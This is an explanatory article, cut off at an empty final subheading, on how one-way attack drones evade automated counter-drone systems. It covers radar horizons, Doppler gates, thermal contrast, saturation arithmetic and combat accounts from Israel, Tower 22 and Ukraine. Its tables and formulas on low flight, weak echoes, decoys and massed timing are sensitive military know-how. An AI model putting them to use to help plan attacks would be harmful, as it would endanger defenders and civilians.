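# How attack drones evade automated counter-drone tracking, and what this shows about learned perception in weapons

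## How an automated counter-drone system finds, follows and identifies a drone

A counter-drone system combines sensors, software and weapons to find drones in the air, work out which are dangerous and stop those. Some systems guard a single airfield or power station, while others link sensors across a whole country. Many grew out of older aircraft and missile defences, which are poorly suited to drones. In *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Watling and Bronk (2024) say this is because drones are small, often slow, numerous and fairly cheap, and often fly low.

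Much of the pressure on these systems now comes from one-way attack drones, which fly to their target and explode there. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed, and Russia builds its own version, the Geran. In September and October 2022 together, Ukraine's forces shot down about 220 Shaheds. In October 2026 alone, they destroyed more than 8,000 Russian drones and missiles, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. Crews cannot follow such numbers by eye, so they leave more of the work to software. Engineers write some of that software as explicit rules and train the rest on examples. Attackers fly the drones low, turn them, send decoys and time their launches to overload the defence. How well these tactics work, and whether they work because the software is trained, depends on which step of the defence they affect.

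### Detection

Suppose a one-way attack drone crosses the edge of a defended area at night, flying at 50 metres a second (180 kilometres an hour). The system first has to turn raw sensor signals into a detection, which is a report that an object was in a certain direction, and perhaps at a certain distance, at a certain moment.

A radar transmits radio pulses and receives their echoes. An echo's delay gives the object's distance, the antenna's direction gives its bearing, and the shift in the echo's frequency (the Doppler shift) gives its speed towards or away from the radar. Because random noise in the receiver sometimes looks like an echo, the software ignores any signal weaker than a threshold set by engineers. A second fixed rule, the Doppler gate, discards returns from objects that are still or moving slowly, because most of these are clutter, meaning unwanted returns from the ground,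 birds, vehicles or weather. The gate works well against aircraft, but many drones are slow enough to be discarded too. A crew can widen the gate, but Watling and Bronk observed that this fills the display with false returns and steeply increases the crew's workload.

Counter-drone systems use radar and other sensors, each of which detects a different part of a drone's signature (its radar echo, heat, sound, radio emissions or appearance). Radar measures distance and speed in nearly any weather, but the echo of a small, low-flying drone is easy to lose in clutter. A visible-light camera records the drone's shape, which helps a person or a program recognise the type, though fog and rain quickly degrade the picture. Thermal cameras record heat, so they work in the dark, but their images have less contrast and detail. Microphones are cheap and give off no signal that an enemy could locate, but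 they work only at short range. Radio receivers can pick up the link between a drone and its operator, sometimes from far enough away to give useful warning. They cannot detect a drone that follows a stored route without transmitting.

Cameras and microphones depend on trained software more than radar does, because a distant drone must be told apart from a bird, a lighting artefact or a passing motorcycle. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Counter-Drone Systems* (2019) noted that many radar products also use algorithms to tell drones from birds. The usual remedy for the limits of any single sensor type is sensor fusion, which combines different types so that one can catch another's errors. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025), a typical research example, feeds radar and sound data into a neural network because birds and small drones return similar radar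 echoes but sound different.

### The track

A single detection shows only where a drone was at one moment. The system therefore combines successive detections into a track, a running estimate of one target's position and velocity.

The software tracks a drone in a repeating loop. It predicts the drone's position by adding velocity multiplied by elapsed time to the last estimated position. If the radar scans that patch of sky every four seconds, the drone in the example should appear 200 metres further along. The software then searches a limited area around the predicted point. If it finds a detection there, it assigns that detection to the track and moves the estimate part of the way from the predicted point to the measured one, since either could be wrong. If the detection lies 40 metres to the left of the prediction and the software trusts both equally, the new estimate lies 20 metres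 to the left, and the estimated velocity also shifts slightly left. A detection that matches no existing track starts a tentative new one, and the software drops any track that goes several rounds without a match.

All of this is fixed arithmetic, and most of it is decades old. Many video trackers instead use a neural network that compares each new frame with a stored image of the target and marks the region that resembles it most. In their survey *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology*, Ding, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe the aim as a continuous lock on the target that survives short gaps, such as when the drone passes behind a building. Both methods assume that the next moment will look much like the last, so a sudden turn adds to the prediction error.

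### Classification

A track gives an object's position and movement. Classification uses the track and the recorded signature to label what the object is, often with a score for how strongly the evidence supports that label.

Air-defence officers infer a crewed aircraft's task from its type, so they take a known fighter flying a known pattern to be probably on patrol. Watling and Bronk argue that this fails with drones, because the same airframe may carry a camera one day and explosives the next, and because designs change often. They suggest comparing several clues. A drone that hovers and transmits constantly is probably observing, while one that flies fast on a steady course and transmits little is probably a one-way attack drone. Silhouette also helps, since long thin wings suit long patrols and a delta wing suits a heavy load. So does engine sound, which people can learn to tell apart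 with little training.

A person can weigh these clues, or the system can use written rules or a classifier. The classifier, often a trained neural network, is the part of the system that decides what kind of object a track is. To train such a network, engineers show it many labelled recordings and adjust its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. Because they never write down a rule for recognizing drones, nobody can read one out of the finished network and check it. *Securing the Skies* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys trained classifiers for radio signals, sound, radar and video. It treats detection, tracking and classification as separate tasks, but many video networks find and label an object in one pass.

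A classifier can make a false negative, missing a real threat, or a false positive, taking a harmless object for a threat. Making a given system more sensitive reduces false negatives but increases false positives. If the sensors follow ten attack drones and 1,000 birds, vehicles and friendly aircraft in one night, a classifier that wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the harmless objects raises 20 false alarms, twice the number of real drones. Making it strict enough to avoid those alarms lets some of the ten drones through. False positives also do damage. During an American exercise in March 2024, Watling and Bronk watched a counter-drone system classify soldiers' personal radios as drones and shut down a whole squadron's communications.

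Telling friendly drones from enemy ones is harder still. Large drones can carry a transponder that answers a coded radio challenge, but most small ones lack the power or payload capacity for it. Too many units launch small drones for anyone to keep a reliable central list of them.

### Decision and aiming

The next step takes in the labelled tracks and the available weapons and produces an order to engage, wait or ignore. The U.S. Army's field manual *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023) gives the sequence as detect, identify, decide and, if needed, engage. A Pentagon task force's 2026 handbook confines artificial intelligence to sorting data, linking reports and flagging anomalies, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026). It allows automation for routine work such as following objects and pointing sensors but leaves people to choose what to engage,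 though it foresees more latitude for machines in combat than at home. The handbook is for American users, so we can infer little from it about what crews elsewhere do under heavy attack. Even when a person must approve each engagement, someone with only a few seconds to do so relies on the label that the software supplied.

The time defenders have depends mostly on how far away they detect the drone. If they detect the example drone 10 kilometres out, they have 200 seconds for the remaining steps, but at 2 kilometres they have only 40. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the same point to Breaking Defense and suggested that machine learning could help most with initial detection.

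Aiming requires a more precise track than warning does. Microphones and most radio receivers give a rough direction, which is enough to point a camera with a laser rangefinder, or a fire-control radar, at the right piece of sky. The more precise sensor then supplies the drone's distance and speed, which are needed to predict where it will be when the shell arrives. If the shell flies for two seconds, the gunner has to fire 100 metres ahead of the example drone. Ballistic formulas calculate the aim point from the track, so any error in the track carries over to the aim point.

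An interceptor drone, a small drone that destroys another by ramming it or exploding beside it, can correct its course until it reaches its target. The design in *Project SCOUT* (2026) links detections over time, discards those that are geometrically implausible and converts the rest into steering commands. Because the detections directly steer the interceptor, a false one that passes the filter can pull it off course.

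### Where the chain breaks

The defence can fail in four ways. The sensors may never detect the drone, in which case no later step runs and the crew may learn of it only when it explodes. The system may lose the track, in which case the crew still know that something is out there, but the software has to find the object again and may have to reclassify it. The system may also attach the old track to a different object nearby. Finally, it may detect the drone but misidentify it.

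The last failure is saturation, in which the attacker sends more targets at once than the defence can track, judge or engage. This can happen even when every component works perfectly. If a gun needs 20 seconds for each target and drones spend 60 seconds within its reach, it can deal with only three of four drones that arrive together.

| Attacker's measure | Step under most strain | Why | Likely failure |
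|---|---|---|---|
| Low flight | Detection | The ground hides the drone until it is close, and clutter surrounds its echo | Never detected, or detected late |
| Weak signature | Detection | The echo, heat or sound stays near or below the sensor's threshold | Never detected |
| Manoeuvre | Track, and then aiming | The drone is not where the software predicted | Track lost, or shot misses |
| Decoy (a cheap drone meant to be mistaken for an armed one) | Classification and decision | The decoy's signature resembles that of the real thing | Misidentified |
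| Massed timing | Decision and aiming | Many tracks need a judgement and a weapon in the same minute | Too many targets |

One evasion method can affect several steps. Flying low keeps a drone beyond the radar horizon for longer, the horizon being the distance past which the Earth's curve hides a target at a given height. The system then detects the drone late and has less time for every later step. Decoys also add to the number of targets, so a defence that cannot tell them from attack drones is saturated sooner.

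### An opponent who chooses the input

Fog, birds and sea spray cause some of the same failures, and engineers have long experience of them. They collect recordings in many conditions and measure how often the system errs. They can reasonably expect a similar rate next winter, because these hazards don't change to exploit the system's errors.

An attacker can learn from results which conditions cause a classifier to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier mislabels 50 of the 1,000 drones in a test, and that all 50 errors occur under one rare condition. If the condition arises by chance, the error rate stays near 5 per cent. If an attacker discovers the condition and can reproduce it on every flight, the rate for those flights can approach 100 per cent, even though the classifier has not changed. The test score is an average over a particular mix of inputs, and an attacker can choose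 a different mix. Researchers study an extreme form of this in the laboratory using adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a trained model misjudges them.

According to Watling and Bronk, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps sent an attack drone towards a base in Jordan in January 2024 along the path that American drones used to return, and the defenders presumed that it was friendly. As far as the account goes, the people on duty made the mistake and no neural network was involved. The problem is therefore older than learned perception, and it also affects fixed rules such as a Doppler gate, where an attacker would prefer to be on one side of the threshold. Air forces have long changed their transponder codes regularly because they assume that the enemy will capture one and copy it. A trained classifier may add a new difficulty, because the defender does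 not know exactly where its boundaries lie and so cannot easily tell which inputs to worry about.

Attackers' choices are limited because a drone still has to carry its warhead, reach its target and be cheap enough to send in large numbers. They also learn slowly because they see little of what happens inside the defence. They may know that a drone did not arrive but not which step caught it.

### Kinds of evidence

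Six kinds of evidence help show how much this matters. Physics and geometry set limits for any radar or gun, but don't show how often attackers get near them. Pilots and air-defence crews describe what happened in particular fights, usually without knowing what the software on either side was doing. Wreckage and captured factories show what attackers actually built. Strike statistics cover thousands of launches, but most of the figures come from governments at war, which have reasons to skew them. Benchmarks are shared recordings that researchers use to compare trackers and classifiers under equal conditions; Dong and colleagues list 22 public datasets and note that these rarely include stealth or jamming. Laboratory attacks directly test whether someone who chooses the input can make a trained model fail, but mostly on research models and outside battlefield conditions.

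## What physics and geometry predict

Flying low, returning a weak echo, turning and arriving in numbers all help drones evade tracking, for reasons engineers understood long before anyone trained a neural network. For each, a simple relation shows roughly how much the attacker can gain and usually how the defender can recover some of that gain. The attacker also gives up payload, fuel, time or money.

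### Low flight and the horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, while the ground curves away beneath them. For an antenna at height h, Pythagoras' theorem puts the horizon at a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little past the straight-line horizon, and engineers usually allow for this by setting R at four-thirds of its true value. A target above the ground has a horizon of its own, and the radar can just detect it when the two horizons meet. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, this comes to

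distance ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height).

The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012), a U.S. Navy reference work, gives the same rule in feet and nautical miles. Applied to an imaginary radar on flat ground and a drone approaching at 50 metres a second, it yields these distances and warning times:

| Drone's height | Antenna at 10 m | Antenna at 100 m |
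|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 84 km, 28 minutes | 113 km, 38 minutes |
| 100 m | 54 km, 18 minutes | 82 km, 27 minutes |
| 30 m | 36 km, 12 minutes | 64 km, 21 minutes |

With the lower antenna, the radar gives less than half as much warning of a drone flying at 30 metres as of one flying at 300 metres. Better software cannot recover the lost warning, because no echo reaches the antenna during that time.

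Raising the antenna helps, but the range it adds grows only with the square root of its height, so each extra minute of warning takes a larger increase in height. Going from 10 to 100 metres adds nine minutes of warning against the lowest drone in the table. A radar on an aircraft or tethered balloon at 1,000 metres would detect that drone at about 153 kilometres, some 51 minutes out, if it were powerful enough. But tall masts are hard to move and easy to find, and aircraft need fuel, crews and replacements.

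The defender can also spread many low radars across the country. The area a radar covers grows with the square of its range, so one with its antenna 10 metres above the ground covers about 22,000 square kilometres against drones at 300 metres but only 4,000 against drones at 30 metres. Covering a country of 600,000 square kilometres would take at least 27 radars against the higher drones and 150 against the lower ones, and more in practice because their circular coverage areas must overlap to leave no gaps. *Are Ukraine drones really exposing gaps in Russia's defense?* (Zhabina, 2026) quotes the Russian military analyst Ruslan Leviev, who thinks an unbroken "air wall" is impossible over a territory as large as Russia's.

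All these distances assume smooth ground. Hills obstruct low beams, according to the textbook *Understanding Radar Systems*, and Leviev adds that high-rise buildings do the same in cities. But in some weather, layers of air trap radio waves and carry them well past the calculated horizon, so an attacker cannot count on staying hidden beyond it.

A low-flying drone has to clear masts, power lines and rising ground, and it passes within range of machine guns and microphones. The horizon shortens the distance at which radar can detect it, but its slow speed makes up for much of the lost warning time. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second at the same height of 30 metres would give the radar less than two and a half minutes of warning, compared with 12 minutes for the drone.

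### Weak echoes

A radar can detect a target only if the target is above the horizon and its echo exceeds the receiver's threshold. The radar's energy spreads out on the way to the target, so the power striking each square metre of it falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return, so the received power falls with the fourth power of distance. The maximum detection range therefore varies with the fourth root of the strength of the target's reflection.

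Making a drone's radar echo 16 times weaker only halves the range at which the radar can detect it, and making the echo 100 times weaker still leaves nearly a third of that range. If a radar can detect an ordinary drone at 40 kilometres, it can detect one with a sixteenth of the echo at 20 kilometres, a distance that takes 400 seconds to cover at 50 metres a second. A drone small enough to return so weak an echo will usually carry less fuel and explosive.

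The same relation makes it hard for a defender to extend a radar's range. The radar engineer Merrill Skolnik notes in *An Introduction to Radar* that doubling the range takes 16 times the transmitter power, which soon becomes uneconomic. Searching less sky is cheaper. In Skolnik's version of the equation for a searching radar, sweeping a sixteenth of the volume in the same time also doubles the range, because the beam spends 16 times longer in each direction. A radar that covers a 22.5-degree sector instead of the full circle gets this benefit but detects nothing outside it, so it needs another sensor to direct it.

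The benefits of low flight and a weak echo also overlap, because a radar's detection range is limited by either the horizon or the strength of the echo, whichever limit is nearer. Suppose a radar could detect a drone at 80 kilometres in open sky, but the drone flies at 30 metres and comes over the horizon at 36 kilometres. Cutting its echo sixteenfold would reduce the open-sky range to 40 kilometres, but the radar could still detect the drone as soon as it came over the horizon.

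Clutter changes this picture in the attacker's favour. When the ground's echo is stronger than the receiver's own noise, the radar has to distinguish the drone's echo from that of the patch of ground around it. Both echoes weaken with distance in the same way, so distance affects their ratio only through the size of the patch. A beam one degree wide is about 175 metres across at 10 kilometres and 350 metres across at 20, so the patch grows in proportion to distance. In Skolnik's formula for this case, range is therefore directly proportional to the drone's echo, and a sixteenfold cut in the echo would reduce a range of 16 kilometres to one.

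More power does not help, because it strengthens the ground's return equally. Narrower beams and shorter pulses help because they shrink the patch of ground. Skolnik derived the relation for a single pulse and a target on the surface, so it is only a guide for a drone some tens of metres up. A radar that filters by speed can also remove much of the ground's return. Still, the relation suggests that a weak echo helps a drone most when the drone also flies low enough to be lost against the ground.

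### Heat against a background

Thermal cameras respond to the difference between an object and its background, so the same drone can be conspicuous or nearly invisible. A clear night sky is very cold at the wavelengths these cameras use, and a warm engine stands out against it. Low cloud is warmer and reduces the difference. Against ground heated by the sun, a drone may show up as a dark patch, which is as useful as a bright one if the software is designed to detect both.

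Distance weakens the contrast once the drone is smaller than a single pixel. Suppose that at five kilometres each pixel covers one square metre of the scene, and the warm part of the drone fills a quarter of it and is eight degrees warmer than the background. The pixel then appears about two degrees warmer than the background. At ten kilometres each pixel covers four square metres, and the difference falls to half a degree. Detection range varies with the square root of the contrast, rather than the fourth root as in radar, because the heat travels only one way. Cutting the contrast to a quarter therefore halves the range, and moisture or dust in the air shortens it further.

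An attacker controls this only in part, because an engine has to give off heat and the background depends on the weather. The defender can place cameras so that approaching drones appear against the sky, though this is harder when they fly near the treetops. The defender can also use a longer lens. If it halves the width of the area each pixel covers, the drone in the example fills the whole pixel and the full eight degrees show. The camera then covers only a quarter of the area it did before and, like the narrow radar beam, needs something else to point it.

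Software can help more here than at the horizon, because a faint signal still reaches the sensor. Averaging 16 frames cuts random noise to a quarter, which by the square-root relation can double the range if the program tracks the drone correctly from frame to frame. If its estimate of the movement is wrong, averaging blurs the drone into the background.

### Slow flight and the speed filter

A radar's Doppler gate discards slow returns, even when the echo is strong. The radar infers speed from the Doppler shift, which equals twice the closing speed multiplied by the transmitted frequency and divided by the speed of light. At 10 gigahertz, the shift is 67 hertz for each metre per second of closing speed, according to the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, or about 3,300 hertz for a drone flying straight at the radar at 50 metres per second.

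The Doppler shift depends only on how fast a target is closing on the radar. For a drone flying at about 50 metres a second, the shift corresponds to its full speed if it heads straight for the radar, to about 35 metres a second if its course lies at 45 degrees to the line from the radar, and to zero if it flies at right angles to that line. Suppose that birds close at up to 15 metres a second and motorway traffic at up to 35, and that the radar discards anything closing more slowly than a set speed, called a gate. A gate at 60 removes all the birds and traffic, but also every drone. A gate at 40 keeps the drone heading for the radar but loses the one on the slanting course. A gate at 20 keeps both but also admits traffic, so cars can be mistaken for drones. No single setting separates the drones from the birds and traffic. A second radar looking from another direction helps, because a drone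 that crosses one radar's line of sight is likely to be closing on the other.

North America's air defenders faced this trade-off publicly in early 2023. After a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the continent, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, adjusted its filters to pick up slower and smaller objects. Fighters shot down three more objects within days. In DefenseScoop's *NORAD adjusts radar 'gates' to sharpen detection of anomalous objects* (2023), officials say the new settings may partly explain the increase in detections. NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, also mentioned a heightened alert, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the filters and how much from people looking harder. The objects were at high altitude and were not attack drones, though the filter works the same way on both.

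The wider gate carried the usual risk of false returns. A Canadian general at NORAD told members of parliament that these could come from birds or even windblown dust (committee record, openparliament.ca). An opening statement at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2023) included a warning that wider settings can overload real-time analysis. In an automated system, the extra returns go to the tracker and the classifier. If the number of harmless tracks doubles and the classifier's error rate stays the same, the number of false alarms doubles too.

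Many radars protect their trackers from such a flood with an automatic threshold, which rises wherever the surrounding echoes are strong. This holds the rate of false alarms steady but, as Skolnik points out, makes the radar less likely to detect a real target. Skolnik recommends avoiding it where possible and notes that a human operator can do without it, since people can usually recognise clutter on a screen. That advice dates from the era of cathode-ray displays and is hard to follow when hundreds of drones arrive in a night. But the threshold shows that automation can make a radar less sensitive even without a trained model.

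A slower drone stays within range of defending guns for longer. A gun that reaches 1.5 kilometres has 60 seconds to engage a drone passing directly overhead at 50 metres a second, and 120 seconds at 25 metres a second.

### Turning while the shell is in the air

An unguided shell can't change course to follow its target, so the gunner has to predict where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. The *Coast Artillery Field Manual*, an American anti-aircraft manual of the 1940s, assumes that the aircraft will fly straight while the crew aims and the shell travels, but states in the same passage that no method can reliably anticipate what the pilot will do.

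If the target starts accelerating at a rate a when the gun fires, it will be ½at² from the predicted point after a flight time t. An acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, about half that of gravity, moves it 10 metres in two seconds. Most attack drones are a few metres across, so a shell aimed accurately at the old course misses.

Displacement grows with the square of flight time, so at one second it is only 2.5 metres. The drone could turn in any direction across the line of fire, so the gunner has to fill a circle with fire. Halving the flight time from two seconds to one cuts the circle's area sixteenfold, from about 314 square metres to about 20. This favours fast shells and guns close to the drone's path, though a gun that waits for the drone to come near has less time to shoot.

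Software can predict a turning drone's path better by allowing for curved motion, but this makes the prediction more sensitive to measurement error. The patent *Target course predictor* distinguishes a linear predictor, which is right only for a target moving at constant velocity, from a curvilinear one that also handles steady acceleration. Suppose a sensor measures the drone's position once a second, with a random error of about one metre each time, and the software has to predict two seconds ahead. Extending a straight line through the last two measurements gives a typical error of 3.6 metres. Fitting a curve through the last three gives about 10 metres, as much as the turn itself would have caused, even when the drone is flying straight. Real systems do better by averaging many more measurements, but they still have to choose between reacting quickly to turns and being steady against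 noise. Frequent, precise measurements ease that choice more than any formula does.

A shell that bursts near the drone and scatters fragments can miss by a few metres and still be effective. An interceptor drone keeps correcting its course, so its error depends on the time since its last correction. If it corrects every fifth of a second, the same acceleration produces an error of only 10 centimetres between updates. The interceptor has to be fast and agile enough to make those corrections, and its sensor has to keep tracking the target throughout, so the difficulty shifts from ballistics to tracking.

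Turning uses extra fuel and shortens the distance an attacking drone can fly. A level turn with a sideways acceleration of half of gravity requires about 12 per cent more lift and raises the drag that comes from lift by about a quarter. A drone that only follows a stored route also cannot detect when it has been fired at, so it would make most of its turns when no shell is coming.

### More targets than time

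Drones can saturate a defence without evading its tracking. The number of targets a defence can engage equals its number of channels (weapons able to engage independently) times the time available, divided by the time each target takes. One channel that takes 20 seconds per target can engage 15 targets in five minutes. If each engagement has a 50% chance of success, the defence stops seven or eight of them on average.

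Adding channels increases the number of drones that can be engaged, as long as the channels don't all depend on one shared step. Five such guns could engage 75 drones in five minutes, but only 30 if one officer has to approve every engagement and takes 10 seconds each time. Ammunition is a separate limit, since a launcher holding eight interceptors can engage at most eight drones before it is reloaded.

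The engagement window depends on how early the defence detects the drones. Five minutes at 50 metres a second is 15 kilometres of flight, so if a late detection leaves only half that distance, the single channel engages seven drones instead of 15. If 15 armed drones and 15 decoys arrive together and the defence cannot tell them apart, on average half of its 15 engagements will go to decoys. A classifier that reliably sorted them would let the gun engage all 15 armed drones instead of seven or eight. This is perhaps the clearest case for learned perception in these calculations, because without the classifier the defence would need a second gun to engage them all.

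Defenders can also lengthen the window by placing weapons in successive layers, so that the second can engage drones that get past the first. Leviev told Zhabina that quantity is the central problem for both Russia and Ukraine, because mass attacks require more defensive hardware than any industry can supply. Supply also limits the attacker. A single channel could engage sixty drones spread evenly over an hour, since they would arrive one a minute. To overload it, the attacker needs many drones ready at once, and must then build up a new stock before the next attack.

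### How often any of it works

These relations give the warning time if a drone flies at 30 metres, but not how many drones fly at that height or how many of those a crew with 12 minutes' notice still fails to stop. Even the physical predictions are less certain than they look. Skolnik warns that the simple radar equation gives "overly optimistic" ranges, partly because it leaves out losses inside the radar and partly because echoes fluctuate from moment to moment. A proper prediction would give the probability of detection at 40 kilometres, which would change with the weather and the drone's angle.

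The formulas do not settle arguments about particular attacks either. On 18 June 2026 Ukrainian drones set fire to a major oil refinery in Moscow, in what Zhabina describes as the largest attack on Russia since the start of the full-scale war. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a former Ukrainian air force officer, attributed the breach to a decaying Russian defence and to better Ukrainian drones, which reflect radar weakly and follow more complex routes. Leviev had recorded no such decay. He estimated that the defenders shot down more than 90 per cent of the drones over Moscow, and thought the rest got through because there were so many. Both accounts are compatible with the physics, since a defence that stops 180 drones out of 200 may never have detected the other 20, or may have tracked all 20 and run out of time to stop them.

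## What pilots and air-defence crews report from combat

People who fought off a raid can sometimes identify which step of the defence failed, something the formulas and the number of drones shot down cannot show. But a pilot knows only about the drones that appeared on the screen. Reporters mostly meet crews that did well, and many soldiers speak anonymously, so outsiders cannot check what they were in a position to see. Crews also describe the attacker's intentions, which they can only infer.

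### The defence of Israel, 13 April 2024

In its first direct attack on Israel, on the night of 13 April 2024, Iran launched 170 one-way attack drones, 120 ballistic missiles and 30 cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *F-15E Crews Recall Mission to Repel Iranian Attack on Israel* (2024). American fighters shot down 80 of the drones.

The most detailed account of how they did it is the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks*. It draws on interviews with U.S. Air Force personnel in October 2025, 18 months after the event, but doesn't name them or say how many there were. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Silver Star Airpower*, published after the Air Force decorated 30 people for the mission, draws on interviews with nine airmen and names those it quotes. The two accounts agree on the main points, but both come from the American side, and some of the same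 people may have given interviews for both.

According to the institute's interviewees, the drones that Iran and its allied militias use typically cruise at about 1,000 feet (300 metres) to save fuel, then drop below 100 feet (30 metres) near a defended area. That descent cuts a low ground radar's warning time by more than half. Some of these drones navigate by inertial sensors alone and transmit nothing, so radio receivers can't detect them either. Around Al Tanf, an American base in Syria, the drones flew at 100 to 200 feet and tried to go round the base, because it had missiles that could shoot them down.

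Iran also seems to have chosen its routes carefully. One interviewee said it knew enough to send the drones around ground-based radar. American planners expected the drones to cross Iraq and the area where Iraq, Syria and Jordan meet, and the first ones did. Later drones came through Saudi Arabia, over the Golan Heights, or out over the Mediterranean and back towards Israel, so the defenders had to watch every direction. The crews inferred the purpose of these routes from the paths they saw. Neither account includes an Iranian planner, who might have given other reasons for some of the detours.

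A fighter looking down from altitude largely avoids the horizon problem, but it has to distinguish the drones from the ground. Major Benjamin Coffey, an F-15E pilot, told CNN that such drones are "on the very edge" of what a fighter can detect, and that nobody had known whether the aircraft's radar could find them, as quoted in Sandboxx's *The incredible true story of American fighters taking on an Iranian drone*. The drones also fly about as fast as a car on an open road. British crews could lower the speed filter on their older radars to zero, but then the radar picked up everything moving in the desert. American crews with newer radars therefore pointed out the drones and sent the British the data.

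The crews made several checks to tell drones from cars before they fired. They first swept the airspace with radar and built a track for each return, which left 20 or more tracks on one screen. They then checked a moving map, since a slow object far from any road was unlikely to be a car. Next they aimed an infrared camera, carried in a pod under the aircraft, at the object and looked for headlights or the heat of a vehicle. Captain Lacie Hester, who operated the sensors and weapons in Coffey's aircraft, noticed on the first sweep that the area was open desert without roads. Coffey concluded that all 20 to 30 returns, which were heading west, were real drones.

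This was sensor fusion with a person classifying the targets, and it depended heavily on the terrain. The interviewees said that a drone near a road complicates the radar picture. The institute's author expects the method to work less well over Europe and cites the night of 10 September 2025, when 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace and Dutch fighters reportedly shot down three. The author suggests that the older radars on Polish aircraft may explain the low number, but allows that nearby towns and strict rules about when to fire could also explain it.

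Neither account gives the number of cars that crews first mistook for drones, or the number of drones they dismissed as cars. Neither mentions a trained classifier, so the night is good evidence that drones and cars are hard to tell apart by speed, but it doesn't show how well software would do it.

The jets did not carry enough missiles to shoot down all the drones. According to the institute, the first line had eight F-15Es with eight missiles each and four F-16s with six each, a total of 88. Even if every missile had hit a drone, nearly half of the 170 would have got past. Most of the jets had fired everything within about 20 minutes. The flash of each launch also blinded pilots wearing night-vision goggles, who had to fly on instruments until they could see again. Because the drones were slow, crews could let some pass and either hand their positions to fresh aircraft or turn round, overtake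 them and attack again.

### Tower 22

Eleven weeks earlier, on 28 January 2024, a drone had struck Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan near Al Tanf, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The institute's text dates this attack to April 2024, which is clearly a mistake because it dates the American retaliation to 2 February.

Officials and investigators have given three explanations for the failure. Early reports said the defenders mistook the drone for a returning American one, and Watling and Bronk give the same account. Within weeks, unnamed officials quoted in The Spokesman-Review said it had probably flown too low to be detected. The Army's investigation then found that the radar had detected something. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the investigation's report through a freedom-of-information request, but the Army withheld more than half of its more than 4,500 pages.

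According to the investigators' timeline, the watch crew was following an American drone at 5.30 in the morning as it finished a flight. A minute later an unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south, but the crew and the base's main surveillance camera stayed on the friendly drone. The attack drone hit the living quarters at 5.35. The soldiers told investigators they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects they judged to be birds or too far away to matter. The investigators blamed them for failing to assess the unknown object, but also listed exhaustion on 12-hour night shifts, a crew leader too junior to feel able to give orders, and a radar that could not classify what it detected.

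If the investigators are right, low flight did not keep the drone hidden. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 12 kilometres in four minutes, which is late warning but enough time for people to run to a bunker. People misjudged what the object was, without software to help them identify it. The investigators thought the attackers may have timed the strike for the landing, when the crew would be looking elsewhere, but this is a guess. The soldiers' account has a weakness too, because people under investigation have reason to describe what they saw as harmless.

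A correct judgement would have saved lives by sending people to shelter, though it might not have stopped the drone. Tower 22 had only electronic equipment meant to disable drones or throw them off course. Four months before the attack, the Army command for the region had turned down the base's request for a system that could shoot drones down. The command also refused it a radar better suited to detecting them.

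### Shaheds that turn when interceptors approach

Ukrainian testimony concerns a different tactic, manoeuvring, and a different defender, the interceptor drone. A pilot on the ground usually steers the interceptor using its camera feed, but some models steer themselves on the final approach. Against those models, a sudden turn by the attack drone might defeat software rather than a pilot.

Euromaidan Press' *Russia once again finds way to evade Ukraine's smartest defenses* (2025) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist who writes as Flash, said Shaheds had begun complex manoeuvres meant to make interceptors less effective. (Ukrainian crews also use the name Shahed for the Russian-built Geran.) On 30 April 2026, by then an adviser to the defence minister, he wrote on Telegram that Shaheds were manoeuvring when interceptors approached. He included photographs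 of a camera and wrote that the system possibly worked from it. UNIAN and NV's *Moscow upgrades its attack drones with evasive maneuver capabilities* (2026) both relay that post, so they count as one source.

Crews saw Shaheds turn, dive and climb, and people who examined wreckage found cameras on it. *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes cameras mounted in several positions, some facing backwards. The claim that the camera detects the interceptor and triggers the turn is an inference, and Beskrestnov presented it as one.

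Other explanations fit the same observations. Lieutenant Nazar Bochkur, deputy commander of an interceptor battery in Ukraine's 23rd Brigade, gave a simpler one in Focus' *Резко падают и убегают* ("They drop sharply and get away"), published in May 2026. He said the cameras let the Shahed's human operator see the interceptor coming. He also described sensors that pick up the control signals of other drones nearby, which would not need a camera. CEPA's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West* also describes the rear-facing cameras as a way to alert an operator, and rates the technique's effect so far as limited.

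Some of these drones may not react to anything. In *Automated shootdown* (2026), an article in The Economist, Ukrainian commanders say that Shaheds began to manoeuvre every couple of minutes to trick algorithms. A drone on such a schedule would easily appear to be responding to a pursuer. If it turns every two minutes, an interceptor pilot who chases it for three will always see at least one turn. Pilots seldom watch a Shahed that nobody is chasing, so they have little to compare it with. Radar tracks could show whether chased drones turn more often than others, but none of these accounts includes that comparison.

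The best evidence that drones evade interceptors automatically is that they repeat the same moves, but this evidence is weak. According to Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs begin to maneuver away from threats*, interceptor operators from Ukraine's National Guard saw a Russian reconnaissance drone make the same evasive moves each time an interceptor came near, which suggested a stored programme. The operators could see no camera on the drone.

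#### Drones with a person at the controls

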